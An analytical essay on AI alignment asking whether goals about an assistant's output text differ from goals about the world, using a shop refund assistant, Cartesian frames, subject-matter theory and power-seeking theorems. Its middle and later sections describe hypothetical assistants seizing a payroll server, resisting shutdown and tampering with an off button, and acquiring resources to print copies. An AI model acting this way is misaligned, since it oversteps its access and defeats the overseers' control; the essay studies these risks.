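A system limited to text can still have a goal about its environment. The usual example of an environment goal is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. If it can act on the world only through a computer terminal, all its actions are text, but its utility is still the number of paperclips in the environment, so it chooses text for its effect on factories.

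The opposite case is a twitching robot with no sensors and no memory. If U(a, t) is the utility of taking action a at time t, the robot has

U(twitch, 0) = 1, and U(a, t) = 0 in every other case.

The robot can't tell one moment from the next, so it always twitches, but it gets utility only for the first twitch. Nothing that happens in the environment afterwards can change that utility. The reply goal works the same way, with two words in place of the twitch.

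| Goal | What its utility depends on |
|---|---|
| Reply goal | Action |
| Command goal, fixed list | Action |
| Command goal, today's parser | Action and environment |
| Refund goal | Environment |
| Copies goal | Environment, plus the assistant's own replies |
| Forecast goal | Action and environment |

This agrees with the earlier rule, under which a text goal gives the same utility to any two worlds with the same string. But goals about observations or internal states are different. An assistant might aim to *see* a notice from the bank that the money has arrived, which it could achieve by forging one. Or it might aim for a counter in its own memory to read "1 refund paid". The counter is inside the boundary, as is the hot chip from the previous section, but the assistant can emit the same string whatever the counter reads. So we have to define a text goal as a goal about what crosses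 the boundary on the way out, not about anything inside it.

Drawing the boundary also leaves open how many crossings count. An assistant that wants as many of its replies as possible to contain "Refund approved" has a pure action goal but still has a reason to avoid being switched off. The twitching robot lacks that reason because only its action at time 0 counts.

### What can the assistant guarantee?

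*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) can help us make the boundary more precise. Many older models of agency have a fixed boundary between agent and environment. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Garrabrant treats the boundary as a "frame", one of many ways to divide up the same possible worlds.

A *Cartesian frame* has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that maps each pair (a, e) to the resulting possible world, written a · e. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) point out in *Cartesian Frames* that this generalises the tables that decision theorists use, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns.

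Let S be a set of worlds, such as all the worlds in which the money arrives. Then

the agent can ensure S if some option a puts a · e in S for every e

the agent can prevent S if some option a keeps a · e out of S for every e

S is *controllable* if the agent can both ensure S and prevent it. Garrabrant restates this definition in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*. In the shop, the assistant picks one of two strings, and the runtime either works or fails.

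| | Runtime works | Runtime fails |
|---|---|---|
| `submit_refund()` | Command sent, money arrives | Command sent, no money |
| "We cannot help" | No command, no money | No command, no money |

The assistant can ensure that a command goes out by choosing the top row and prevent it by choosing the bottom one, so the string is controllable. It can also prevent the refund by choosing the bottom row, but it can't ensure the refund, because the top row includes a world where no money is refunded. The refund therefore isn't controllable in this frame, which gives the second repair the distinction it needs between the refund and the string.

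A text goal is also easy to recognise here because it gives every world in a row the same utility. The command goal with a fixed list scores 1 in both worlds in the top row and 0 in both worlds in the bottom row. The refund goal scores 1 and 0 in the top row, so it is a world goal.

Suppose the runtime is perfectly reliable and we count it as part of the agent. Then the right-hand column disappears. Sending the command always brings the money and declining never does, so the agent can control the refund too. Each row contains only one world, so *every* goal, including the refund goal, gives the same utility across each row. By this test, the refund goal has become a goal about output.

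We would get the same table if we left the runtime outside the system and assumed that it never fails. The refund was controllable because the runtime was reliable, regardless of which side of the boundary the runtime was on. Controllable sets describe what an agent can bring about, and Garrabrant says explicitly that they leave out what it wants.

If we move an *unreliable* runtime inside the agent, the agent has four options, including "send the command and have the runtime fail", which treats the failure as a choice. Garrabrant also proves that an agent can't observe anything it controls, as long as the environment has at least one option. An assistant that reads a notice about the runtime observes whether the runtime is working. If we draw the boundary around both of them and let the pair choose whether the runtime works, the combined agent can no longer observe this.

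The string is also controllable only if we leave some possibilities out of the table. In one of Garrabrant's examples, a person can control whether they carry an umbrella until we add a column in which a meteor hits the Earth before they are born. If we add a column in which the shop loses power before the assistant produces its first token, the assistant can prevent the command from going out but can't ensure that it does, so the string has the same status that the refund had before. We can restore control by assuming that there is no power cut, just as we made the refund controllable by assuming that the runtime works. It is more reasonable to assume that there is no power cut than that the bank works flawlessly, but the difference is only one of degree.

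Two systems can also control something together that neither controls alone. A commenter on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* found a small example, and Garrabrant withdrew a claim because of it. In the shop, an assistant at the payments desk might always be able to pay a refund claim but not always be able to stop one from being paid, because an automatic rule sometimes pays claims that the assistant leaves alone. Another assistant, at the disputes desk, might always be able to reject a claim, but its payments sometimes fail. Neither assistant controls the refund. If the runtime decides which desk gets the claim, the runtime and the two assistants together control the refund, since they can send the claim to payments to ensure a refund or to disputes to prevent one.

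The two descriptions are consistent because they put the boundary in different places. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point about companies, which we can treat as one agent, as a set of departments or as a set of employees. They also show that a frame depends on how finely it describes the world. If our possible worlds record only payments, "We cannot help" and "Please wait" may lead to the same results in every column, and the theory treats such options as a single option. We could not state a preference between the two sentences in that frame, so to state a goal about text, we need possible worlds detailed enough to include the text.

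### Probabilities, strings or payments?

A language model's outputs pass through several pieces of software, and we could draw the boundary between the system and its environment after any of them. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) raises this problem for much simpler programs. If a programmer writes the agent and its environment as one long list of instructions, it may be unclear which instructions belong to the agent and which to the environment.

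*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice of boundary affects the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Researchers can often treat a step that prepares the data as part of either the agent or the environment. The learning problem is the same either way, but its value functions, which give the reward a system can expect, differ. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes one of Jiang's cases, in which the agent could include the random-number generator and all the layers of a neural network, or only the last few layers.

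In the shop, suppose the network gives the refund command a 64 percent chance, and keep the earlier success rates of 99 percent for the parser and 98 percent for the payment service. With the refund goal, the value of the assistant's output is

0.64 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.62 if the output is a set of probabilities

0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.97 if the output is the command

0.98 if the output is an accepted order

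The line also changes which goals are about output.

| Where the line falls | What crosses it | "Refund approved" is emitted | Today's parser accepts the command | The money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the network | Probabilities | Beyond the line | Beyond the line | Beyond the line |
| After the sampler | A string | Output | Beyond the line | Beyond the line |
| After the runtime | Displayed text and payment orders | Output | Output | Beyond the line |

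If we draw the boundary around the network alone, even the goal about the reply is a goal about the world. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so whether the network can ensure or prevent a string depends on the sampler. The network can ensure a string if the operator has set the sampler to always take the most likely token, but not at an ordinary temperature. The network also reads each sampled token before it scores the next one, so with this boundary the reply so far is something the network observes.

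Drawing the line after the sampler best fits the definition of a text goal, because that definition concerns the string a system emits. This line is also close to where engineers divide the model from the rest of the software. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, the runtime usually builds the prompts, stores the memory, controls which tools the model may use, and sets the rules for stopping and retrying. The model can use information about these things only if the runtime writes it into the model's input.

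This division can put parts of a single goal on different sides. Suppose the model aims only to emit a command from a fixed list, while the runtime checks with the bank and resends any payment that fails. If the payment service succeeds 98 percent of the time and failures are independent, one retry raises the success rate to 99.96 percent. Retrying failed payments distinguished the refund goal from the command goal, and here the combined system does this although the model alone does not. An engineer could truthfully say that the model has a text goal, while a customer using the whole product would still see something that persists until she gets her money.

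The reverse can also happen. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes how developers increasingly train models on the results of long sequences of tool use. The model can then learn when to stop, which tool to choose and how to recover from an error, even though it still sends the runtime the same kind of text. In the shop, an engineer could delete the retry rule after such training and find that the assistant now asks for the payment again. The persistence would have moved from the runtime into the model without any change to the interface between them. So we can't tell from a diagram of the software whether a goal is in the model or the runtime.

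### The assistant's own line

Perhaps the boundary that matters is the one in the assistant's own model of its situation, if it has one. An agent that plans uses its own picture of its options and their consequences. For example, a cashier who presses the refund key probably thinks of the action as refunding somebody, and may not think about the key at all.

Suppose two assistants both send `submit_refund()`. One represents its action as sending a command, and the other represents it as paying the customer. When the bank fails, the first has done what it set out to do, while the second has tried to act and not managed it, so trying again looks like finishing the job. An engineer who draws the line after the sampler would describe their outputs identically. (Telling them apart from their behaviour is hard for the reasons given earlier, so we would probably have to look inside.)

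In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws a related distinction that doesn't require a system to have an explicit picture of itself. Each step of a computation has consequences within the intended algorithm, such as changing the numbers that a later step uses. These consequences would be the same if the program ran in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean, with all its data encrypted. Each step may also have consequences that run through the outside world.

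Byrnes calls processing *within-universe* if no step is more or less likely because of its anticipated consequences in the outside world. Otherwise the processing is *4th-wall-breaking*, after the theatre term for actors who acknowledge the audience. The anticipation doesn't have to be an explicit prediction. A robot that learns by trial and error may first move its arm at random, get a reward, and then move the arm more often. The later movements break the fourth wall because they happen partly as a result of what the arm does in the world. A simulated robot that learns the same way inside a computer game doesn't break it, because the rewards come from inside the program.

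With the reply goal, the assistant could choose its two words through within-universe processing. It would have the same reason to write them in the bunker, where there is no customer, employee or bank. But the refund goal requires steps that happen because of what the bank will do.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay made almost the same objection that this report examines, saying they couldn't imagine a processing step without consequences in the outside world. Byrnes agreed that every step has some, but gave the old example of a butterfly that flaps its wings in Mexico and might cause a tornado in Kansas months later. Even if it does, the tornado isn't why the butterfly flapped, and knowing about the tornado wouldn't help anyone explain how the butterfly works. The reply is persuasive because Byrnes accepts that emissions have effects and asks only whether the effects explain the emission.

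Self-knowledge doesn't show which kind of processing a system does. Byrnes imagines a network that has to predict its own internal activity from a moment earlier, along with everything else. It could learn a lot about itself this way, but it would break the fourth wall only if it started to shape its current activity to make the next prediction easier.

### Could training produce the second kind?

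Byrnes was writing about one component of a larger AI, a model of the world that learns by guessing existing data. He hoped that this training would produce only within-universe processing, but called that a low-confidence hunch. He was more confident that a system limited to such processing wouldn't steal computing power or resist being switched off.

Byrnes bases this hunch on the fact that training changes a network in small steps, each of which should lower the loss. If a network takes no account of its effects on the world, he expects that taking a little account of them wouldn't improve its guesses about fixed data, so training wouldn't reinforce that first step.

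He adds that backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, in effect has a boundary built into it. Let f(θ) be the loss that the formula gives for weights θ, and let F(θ) be the loss that the computer records. These are normally equal. But suppose that running the network with certain weights disturbs the memory chip, so that the computer records a loss of 0 where the formula gives 3.9. Training by trial and error would keep those weights, because it selects weights by F. Backpropagation works out the slope of f from the program's intended operations, which don't include disturbing the chip, so it has no tendency to keep or strengthen this effect.

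A second commenter doubted the hunch, arguing that training might find a network that plans to affect the world even if no step had rewarded such planning, because a network like that is a simple way to do well at the task. Byrnes accepted this for a robot that runs a factory. The robot has to plan in the real world anyway, so the simplest design might combine that ability with some simple goal of its own. But he thought that a network that only guesses data could do just as well without the ability to plan in the world, and would be simpler. The commenter thought the ability would add little complexity, because a network that models the world well and searches through strategies for making good guesses already has most of what it needs to plan.

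They did not resolve the disagreement, which depends on whether planning in the world is an extra piece of machinery or a by-product of being good at prediction, and neither of them had a measurement. Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about a similar kind of system. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that advanced AI systems trained to imitate would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a hypothetical subroutine inside the imitator.

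Byrnes himself gives the best reason to doubt that any barrier between the two kinds of processing is perfect. Some people believe that we live in a computer simulation, and a few of them may have tried to influence whoever is running it. If they are right, then ordinary thinking about the world has occasionally turned into an attempt to reach outside it, even though nothing in the simulation was designed to produce that. A network that predicts such a person in enough detail might carry out the person's plan. The first commenter also pointed out that a good predictor of text has to understand computer break-ins, because people write about them. Byrnes answered that a system can know how other programs manipulate things without treating its own steps as part of the world it describes.

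Byrnes seems right that within-universe processing rules out deliberate interference. A system that tries to make things happen in the world is breaking the fourth wall by definition, so a within-universe system can't do this, contrary to the second commenter's first reply. How training produced the system is a separate question. But Byrnes's claim that a within-universe system wouldn't hurt anyone except by freak accident is too strong for a system whose output people read. The assistant with the reply goal can regularly mislead a customer even if no step in its processing happens because of her.

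For the shop assistant, the answer depends heavily on how the shop trained it. If the shop rewarded it for completed refunds, the outside world affected which habits it kept, as it did for the robot with the arm. The dispute about simplicity matters for a system that never had such training.

### Is the line only on our map?

A more general objection is that nature doesn't contain any of these boundaries. A server, its power supply, the bank and the customer are all parts of one physical world, and we draw the line around "the assistant" ourselves. Abel and colleagues defend a broad version of this view, arguing that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a reference frame, which includes a choice of boundary, and that this choice is arbitrary. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which we can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings,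 depending on how the person is using it.

We choose the boundary, but we have better reasons for some choices than for others. A boundary around half the sampler and one of the bank's printers would be useless for predicting anything. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* suggests that when we talk about separate things, we are drawing lines around parts that are relatively connected and stable. Abel and colleagues mention predictive and explanatory power as a possible way to choose, but leave open which principles are defensible.

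Some facts also stay the same wherever we draw the boundary. The string comes before the payment on the route from model to money, so we can count neither as an output, only the string, or both, but never only the payment. The objector can therefore conclude that "this assistant has a text goal" is incomplete until we say which system we mean. The claim can still mark a real difference, just as a car can be faster than a bicycle even though speed is always relative to something.

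The objection is more troubling if the boundary that matters is the one the assistant draws around itself, because the assistant might redraw it. In Demski and Garrabrant's terms, it might start out thinking like Alexei, who plays the game from outside, and then discover that it is like Emmy, who is part of the game. Nobody knows how this discovery would affect its goal.

A system that discovered it was part of the physical world would probably keep acting, as people did when they stopped believing that their minds were separate from it. But a goal about its own output might not keep its meaning. Consider a system that cares only about how it maps inputs to outputs, the kind porby hopes for. If it came to think of the whole universe as itself, a goal about its own behaviour would become a goal about everything. It might also come to see "become a different kind of agent" as one of its available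 actions, and rewrite itself as an agent without the original restriction. Both possibilities are speculative.

A goal can also fail to apply when an agent's picture of the world changes. Suppose Alice's preferences are about arrangements of things in three dimensions, and she learns that the world has four. Her old preferences don't determine how good a four-dimensional arrangement is. She might extend them in a way that seems natural to her, or stop and ask what she should want now that she knows more.

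The assistant with the reply goal could face a modest version of Alice's problem. It aims to write "Refund approved" in its reply. It may at first have pictured its words as simply leaving it, and later learned about the sampler, the log and the customer's browser. Then one customer's connection drops just after the sampler finishes. The assistant has nothing left to do if "my reply" means the characters the sampler returned, but it has a reason to care about her internet connection if "my reply" means the letters on her screen. Training might never have settled which of these it meant, because the characters and the letters had always appeared together before.

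## Can the breadth of the target separate them?

However the assistant interprets "my reply", its target is only two words in one conversation. A refund seems bigger because it involves a bank, an account and a customer. This suggests a third repair, which is to treat text goals as narrow and world goals as broad.

A goal could be narrow because it distinguishes between only a few kinds of possible world, or because it covers only a small region of space and time. A goal can have either of these properties without the other.

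### Counting worlds

Three yes-or-no facts give eight possible worlds: whether this reply contains "Refund approved", whether the customer's money arrives, and whether one other copy of the words exists somewhere, such as on a printed sheet in another town. In the table, the reply and refund goals each score 1 if the assistant reaches them, and the copies goal scores one point per copy.

| World | Words in this reply | Money arrives | Copy elsewhere | Reply goal | Refund goal | Copies goal |
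|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | No | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant reaches the reply goal in four of the eight worlds and the refund goal in four, so we can't identify the text goal by counting the worlds where each goal is reached. The tie also depends on how we describe the worlds. If we record whether the money came by bank transfer or in cash, there are 12 worlds, and the assistant reaches the refund goal in eight and the reply goal in six, even though neither goal has changed.

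Counting the groups into which a goal sorts the worlds doesn't separate text goals from goals about the world either. The reply goal and the refund goal both make two groups, and the copies goal makes three, but a text goal can make far more. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible replies of ten tokens, and a utility function that gives each of them a different number is still a text goal.

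The goals differ in which worlds they group together. The reply contains the words in worlds 1 to 4, so the reply goal gives all four the same score. The refund goal gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the copies goal gives them 2, 1, 2 and 1.

### Entirely about the string

The philosopher David Lewis used groupings like these to explain what a statement is about. His essay *Statements partly about observation* (1988) concerns empiricists, who tie the meaning of statements to observation. A strict empiricist might accept only statements that are entirely about observation, but that would exclude much of science, which is also about hidden causes. A more sensible empiricist also accepts statements that are partly about observation. Both need to define "entirely about".

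Lewis treats a subject matter as a partition of possible worlds, which we can also think of as a question. In *Subject matter*, Plebani and Spolaore explain this with one of his examples, the number of stars. The question "How many stars are there?" puts all the worlds with no stars in one group, all the worlds with one star in another, and so on. A statement is entirely about the number of stars if it is never true in one world and false in another world of the same group.

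If we replace truth with utility, we get the rule this report has used from the start. A text goal is entirely about which string the assistant emits. The refund goal isn't a text goal, because worlds 1 and 3 have the same string but different scores.

Lewis's theory also explains what is right about the original objection. In *Things qua truthmakers* (2003), he points out that styrofoam is a kind of plastic, so a proposition entirely about styrofoam is also entirely about plastic. The most inclusive subject matter, which he calls being, covers everything that exists and what all of it is like, and every proposition is entirely about it. In this sense the objector is right that every goal is about the world, but only some goals are also entirely about the string, just as only some propositions about plastic are entirely about styrofoam.

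Two subject matters are *orthogonal*, in Lewis's sense, if every answer to one is compatible with every answer to the other. The number of dodos and the number of goats are orthogonal, to use Plebani and Spolaore's example. So are whether the reply contains the words and whether the money arrives, since all four combinations appear in the table. An assistant can therefore aim at the words and be indifferent to the money, even when one almost always brings about the other.

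As an account of what statements are about, the theory gives most statements too many subject matters. It counts every statement as entirely about being, and also as entirely about the yes-or-no question of whether it is true. Plebani and Spolaore think neither is usually what we mean by a statement's topic. They suggest using emphasis to find the topic. "Fiona is happy" can answer "Who is happy?" or "How is Fiona?", depending on which word the speaker stresses.

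The same ambiguity may explain why people confuse the reply goal with the copies goal. The sentence "This reply contains 'Refund approved'" can answer either "What does this reply contain?" or "Which replies contain 'Refund approved'?" The second question covers every reply that anyone writes, while the reply goal concerns only one.

Hawke (2017) argues in *Theories of Aboutness* that Lewis's theory and several rivals all fail some reasonable tests for a theory of topics. But to tell a goal about text from a goal about the world, we only have to check whether the goal is entirely about the string. We can do that without identifying the goal's single correct topic.

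Text goals may distinguish a huge number of worlds, but they never distinguish two worlds with the same string, so the claim that they distinguish fewer worlds needs a small correction.

### The goal that fills the world with text

The other kind of breadth is how much space and time a goal covers, which Shimi's imaginary ball was meant to measure. The refund goal covers one payment to one account. The copies goal is only about text, but it covers every place where a copy of "Refund approved" could ever exist.

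In 2015 Tim Urban told a story on the blog Wait But Why about an AI with a similar goal. A start-up builds Turry, a simple AI with a mechanical arm, and has it practise writing the same friendly note to customers over and over. Turry later becomes superintelligent and begins converting the Earth's resources, including people, into what it needs to write more notes.

The copies goal leads in this direction even without a superintelligence. Suppose the assistant controls a printer that produces 20 pages a minute, with 100 copies of the words on each page. It could print 2,000 copies a minute, or about 1.05 billion a year. Alternatively, it could spend the first six months earning money instead of printing, then buy ten more printers. The eleven printers would produce about 5.8 billion copies in the remaining six months. An assistant that wants only copies would therefore spend half the year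 making none, and an observer might reasonably conclude that it wanted money.

The assistant may not even keep using printers. The words take up 15 bytes, so a one-terabyte disk can hold about 67 billion copies, more than the printer could produce in 60 years. If stored copies count, the assistant has a reason to abandon paper and acquire disks. The definition of a copy therefore heavily affects which things this goal makes valuable, while it hardly matters for the reply goal.

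The copies goal also gives no extra weight to the assistant's own reply. In the table, world 4, where only this reply contains the words, has the same score as world 7, where only the printed sheet does. An assistant with the copies goal would write something else in its reply if that persuaded the customer to print two copies.

The copies goal is a text goal in one sense, because it is entirely about how many copies exist, and copies are text. But if we redefine text goals this way, they will include Turry's goal, and nobody would then have a reason to hope that text goals are safe.

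### When is power useful?

In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo accepts that self-preservation, resources and better technology are useful for many goals. But he argues that this leads to dangerous influence-seeking only if an agent's final goals are large-scale enough to benefit from such means, and if the agent pursues those means even when doing so leads to extreme outcomes.

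"Scale" is one of six traits that Ngo uses to describe agents, and it means that an agent's choices are sensitive to the effects of its plans over long distances and times. The other traits are awareness of itself as part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, internal unity and flexibility. Each comes in degrees. For example, a satellite navigation system chooses by outcomes to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around traffic, but few people worry about its goals.

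For the shop, Ngo's argument gives a sensible ordering of the goals. A thousand extra printers would help a lot with the copies goal, but would do nothing for a customer who already has her money back or a reply that already contains the right two words. So the refund goal, which is about the world, seems safer than the copies goal, which is about text in the everyday sense.

Time may matter more than distance. A commenter on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, a forum discussion about what kinds of minds AI systems might become, suggests that instrumental convergence comes from caring about what will happen in the future. The commenter applies this to language models that output text. Training may make them prefer not only to be helpful and honest now but also to stay that way, and this second preference gives them a reason to resist changes to themselves. In the shop, this is the difference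 between wanting this reply to be polite and wanting future replies to be polite.

The commenter adds an exception for cases where other concerns override concerns about the future. This exception also matters for narrow goals.

### How far would an assistant go for two words?

Suppose the assistant has the reply goal, its reply is due in an hour, and until then it can send commands to the shop's other computers. Its server has a 1 percent chance of crashing before the reply goes out. A second server, which currently runs the payroll, could take over after nine out of ten crashes. Securing it would cut the chance of failure to 0.1 percent.

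leave the payroll server alone: expected utility = 0.99

take over the payroll server: expected utility = 0.999

An assistant that maximises expected utility and has no other goal takes control of the server. This raises its chance of success by only 0.009, but nothing counts against the gain, because wages don't appear in the reply goal. If a third server could also step in nine times out of ten, the assistant would have a reason to secure that one too, raising its chance to 0.9999. It could add every available server without the chance ever reaching 1.

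Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), described the same problem using the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Soares imagines that the broom runs a program that looks for the action with the highest expected score. Even though filling one cauldron sounds like a limited task and extra buckets earn no extra points, a program that assigns a 99.9 percent probability to the cauldron being full will use any spare resources to raise that probability slightly. The broom might keep fetching water in case there is a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

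A narrow target therefore doesn't guarantee narrow means. This is a problem for Ngo's argument as it applies to perfect maximisers, since they would pursue any benefit, however small. It is less of a problem for systems that also care about other things, because then the size of the benefit matters.

For example, suppose the assistant loses 0.001 in utility for each server it takes over. The payroll server is still worth taking, since it adds 0.009. The next server adds only 0.0009, so the assistant leaves it alone. If the assistant lost 0.02 per server, it wouldn't take any, since even perfect security could add only 0.01.

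Drawbacks like this do much less to deter an assistant with the copies goal. Suppose taking over a server for a backup is as bad for the assistant as losing one copy of the words. With the reply goal, the assistant would lose 1 to gain 0.009, so it doesn't bother. With the copies goal and a plan to print a billion copies, a 1 percent chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10 million copies. The backup reduces that expected loss by 9 million copies, which far outweighs the one copy's worth of value the assistant gives up.

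Making a text goal safer can turn it into a world goal, which is an odd result for anyone who hopes that text goals are safe. The reply goal on its own has no penalty for taking over servers. If the shop adds one, the same reply gets a higher utility when the assistant has left the servers alone than when it has taken them over, so by the rule the goal is now a world goal.

The shop could also tell the assistant to accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. The ordinary server already passes this test, so the assistant has no reason to secure another one, but the rule doesn't discourage or forbid doing so.

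An off switch is harder to add than it sounds. If an engineer might shut the assistant down during the hour, the reply might fail, so the reply goal gives the assistant a reason to prevent the shutdown. Soares considers a button that changes the goal to "be suspended", but the system then has a reason to control whether anyone presses it. We could adjust the scores so that the system expects the same utility either way. But this is equivalent to assuming that nobody will ever press the button, so the system would approve an update that deletes the button as unused code.

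In an ordinary chat, most of this can't happen. The assistant has no hour to prepare and can't send commands before it replies, so it can't use the payroll server to affect its reply. The server case needs an assistant that can act before the emission, knows the emission might fail, maximises, and has no competing reason to leave the server alone. If any of these conditions is missing, the assistant may have no reason to take the server, or may not act on the reason it has. Engineers control the first condition fairly directly, and they make it easier to meet whenever they give an assistant more tools and longer tasks.

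### Which preferences favour staying switched on?

So far we have looked at single goals. Alex Turner and colleagues have asked what most goals would favour in a given environment.

Turner, Smith and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), prove that when a system moves between states by choosing actions, certain symmetries in its environment are enough to make seeking power the best behaviour for most goals. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), illustrate the idea with the video game *Pac-Man*. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can end up with either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. We can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple in six ways. The ghost has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so two thirds of these goals favour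 staying alive, because two of the three possible endings require it.

Turner and Tadepalli also show that this holds even for a system that makes imperfect choices, as long as we can *retarget* it. Retargeting a system means changing some setting, such as its utility function, to reliably change which outcome it brings about. A program that walks into the ghost whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

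The result depends on what we attach utilities to. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every action except "down" leads to death. If we attach utilities to final outcomes, "down" is the best action for most goals, because most outcomes require the player to survive. If we attach them to the first action itself, another action comes first in four fifths of the rankings, and the player dies.

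We can build a similar case in the shop. The assistant first outputs a command to log off or stay on. It then writes two more strings, each either "Refund approved" or "Please wait". If it has logged off, the runtime discards these strings and the customer sees a blank screen. Suppose the assistant picks whatever leads to the result it ranks highest, and we count every possible ranking of the results equally, leaving out ties.

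| What the assistant's preferences concern | Possible results after logging off | Possible results after staying on | Share of rankings that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence of strings it writes | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Everything the customer sees | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The last thing the customer sees | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

The first row concerns *action histories*, the complete records of what the assistant does. For every ranking that favours logging off, we can swap the two sets of four sequences and get a ranking that favours staying on, so neither choice has an advantage. An assistant following one of these rankings, picked at random, would probably produce an arbitrary-looking series of strings.

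In the second row, most rankings favour staying on because logging off leaves only one possible result. This effect grows quickly. If the assistant writes ten strings after the command instead of two, the customer could see 1,024 different sequences, and 1,024 of every 1,025 rankings favour staying on. The effect is weaker in the third row because many different sequences end the same way.

The table supports the hope for text goals only on the strong assumption that the assistant keeps writing after it has logged off. On that assumption, preferences about what the assistant writes don't generally favour staying on, which gives the even split in the first row, while preferences about what happens as a result usually do. If logging off actually stops the program, only one sequence is possible afterwards, and four fifths of the rankings in the first row favour staying on, as in the second.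 The assumption suits Alexei, who can always press the buttons, but events in the world can stop Emmy, or a real assistant, from acting at all. This is also why the possible crash gave the assistant a reason to secure the payroll server.

The fractions describe a collection of possible preferences, but a shop won't choose its assistant's goal from that collection at random. For example, the table of scores that imitates the refund goal is one of the preferences over action histories. If logging off means that the customer never gets paid, that table favours staying on as strongly as the refund goal does, even though half the preferences of that kind don't.

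Suppose an engineer gives the shop an archive that stores every string the assistant writes, including those that the runtime throws away. If we count preferences over everything that happens, including the contents of the archive, there are four possible results after either command, and the share that favours staying on falls to one half. The share falls only because we are now counting preferences about the archive, and an assistant with the refund goal is no more willing to log off than before.

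Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, summarises the idea behind such theorems roughly as follows: a wide variety of agents will find power useful and will therefore pursue it. To judge whether both parts are true, we need to know which goals training is likely to produce and whether the resulting system would act on a small advantage. Turner and Tadepalli themselves note that reinforcement learning may not produce systems that try to maximise their reward. They speculate that more useful training methods will be easier to retarget, which would strengthen the tendency to seek power, but this is a prediction about future engineering that they have not proved.

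### Narrow and wide goals of both kinds

The two kinds of breadth combine in four ways, and the shop has an example of each. The last column is based on assumed failure probabilities of 1 percent for the reply and 3 percent for the refund.

| Goal | Entirely about what the assistant writes? | What it covers | Most that extra power could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply goal | Yes | One reply | 0.01 |
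| As many of its own replies as possible contain the words | Yes | The assistant's whole working life | No fixed limit |
| Refund goal | No | One payment | 0.03 |
| Copies goal | No | Everywhere, at any time | No fixed limit |

Lewis's partitions correct the idea that text goals distinguish fewer worlds. They match the second column, and therefore the distinction between text and world. The amount of space and time a goal covers is a better guide to danger, because goals with no fixed limit are the ones that can justify seizing resources even when that requires sacrifices. It is still only a rough guide, since a reckless maximiser with the reply goal could do more damage than a cautious assistant that wants its future replies to be polite.

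If this is right, a shopkeeper should worry more about a change down the table, from the reply goal to the goal about all of the assistant's replies, than about a change from the reply goal to the refund goal. Training might not reveal the first change. Ngo points out that developers always train systems on tasks that are small compared with the real world, so a system with large-scale goals must have generalised them from small ones. He thinks this is likely, partly because people did something similar. Evolution never selected anyone for caring about events several centuries away, yet some people devote their lives to them. He also expects developers to encourage it, since they will want AI systems that can do long-term jobs such as running a company.

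Suppose the shop trains its assistant on one conversation at a time and rewards it whenever the reply contains "Refund approved". An assistant whose goal is to put those words in its current reply would earn full reward, as would one whose goal is to put them in as many replies as possible. The two would behave differently if the shop gave them a way to bring in more customers, because more customers would mean more replies.

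## Is accurate prediction a goal about text or about the world?

The forecast goal is as narrow as the reply goal, since it concerns one number about one item on one day. By the rule used so far, it is a goal about the world, because the number has to match the day's sales. But an ideal forecaster doesn't care whether the lamps sell, as long as the forecast can't affect the sales.

Suppose the assistant writes its forecast in the morning and the shop keeps it sealed until closing time. Let p be the stated chance that the lamps sell out, and q the true chance. The expected squared error is

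q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The second measures how uncertain the sales are, and nothing the assistant writes can change it, so the assistant does best by stating q. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if stating the true chance always gives the best expected score. With a sealed forecast, then, the assistant has a world goal but no reason to influence the shoppers, because no causal path runs from its output through them to its score. (If it could also email them, it would have a reason to make their behaviour more predictable.)

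### When shoppers read the forecast

Now the shop displays the forecast next to the lamps. Two lamps are left and three shoppers are undecided. Each shopper takes a high forecast as a sign that the lamps are worth having, and tries to buy one with chance p, independently of the others. The lamps sell out if at least two shoppers try, so the true chance is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

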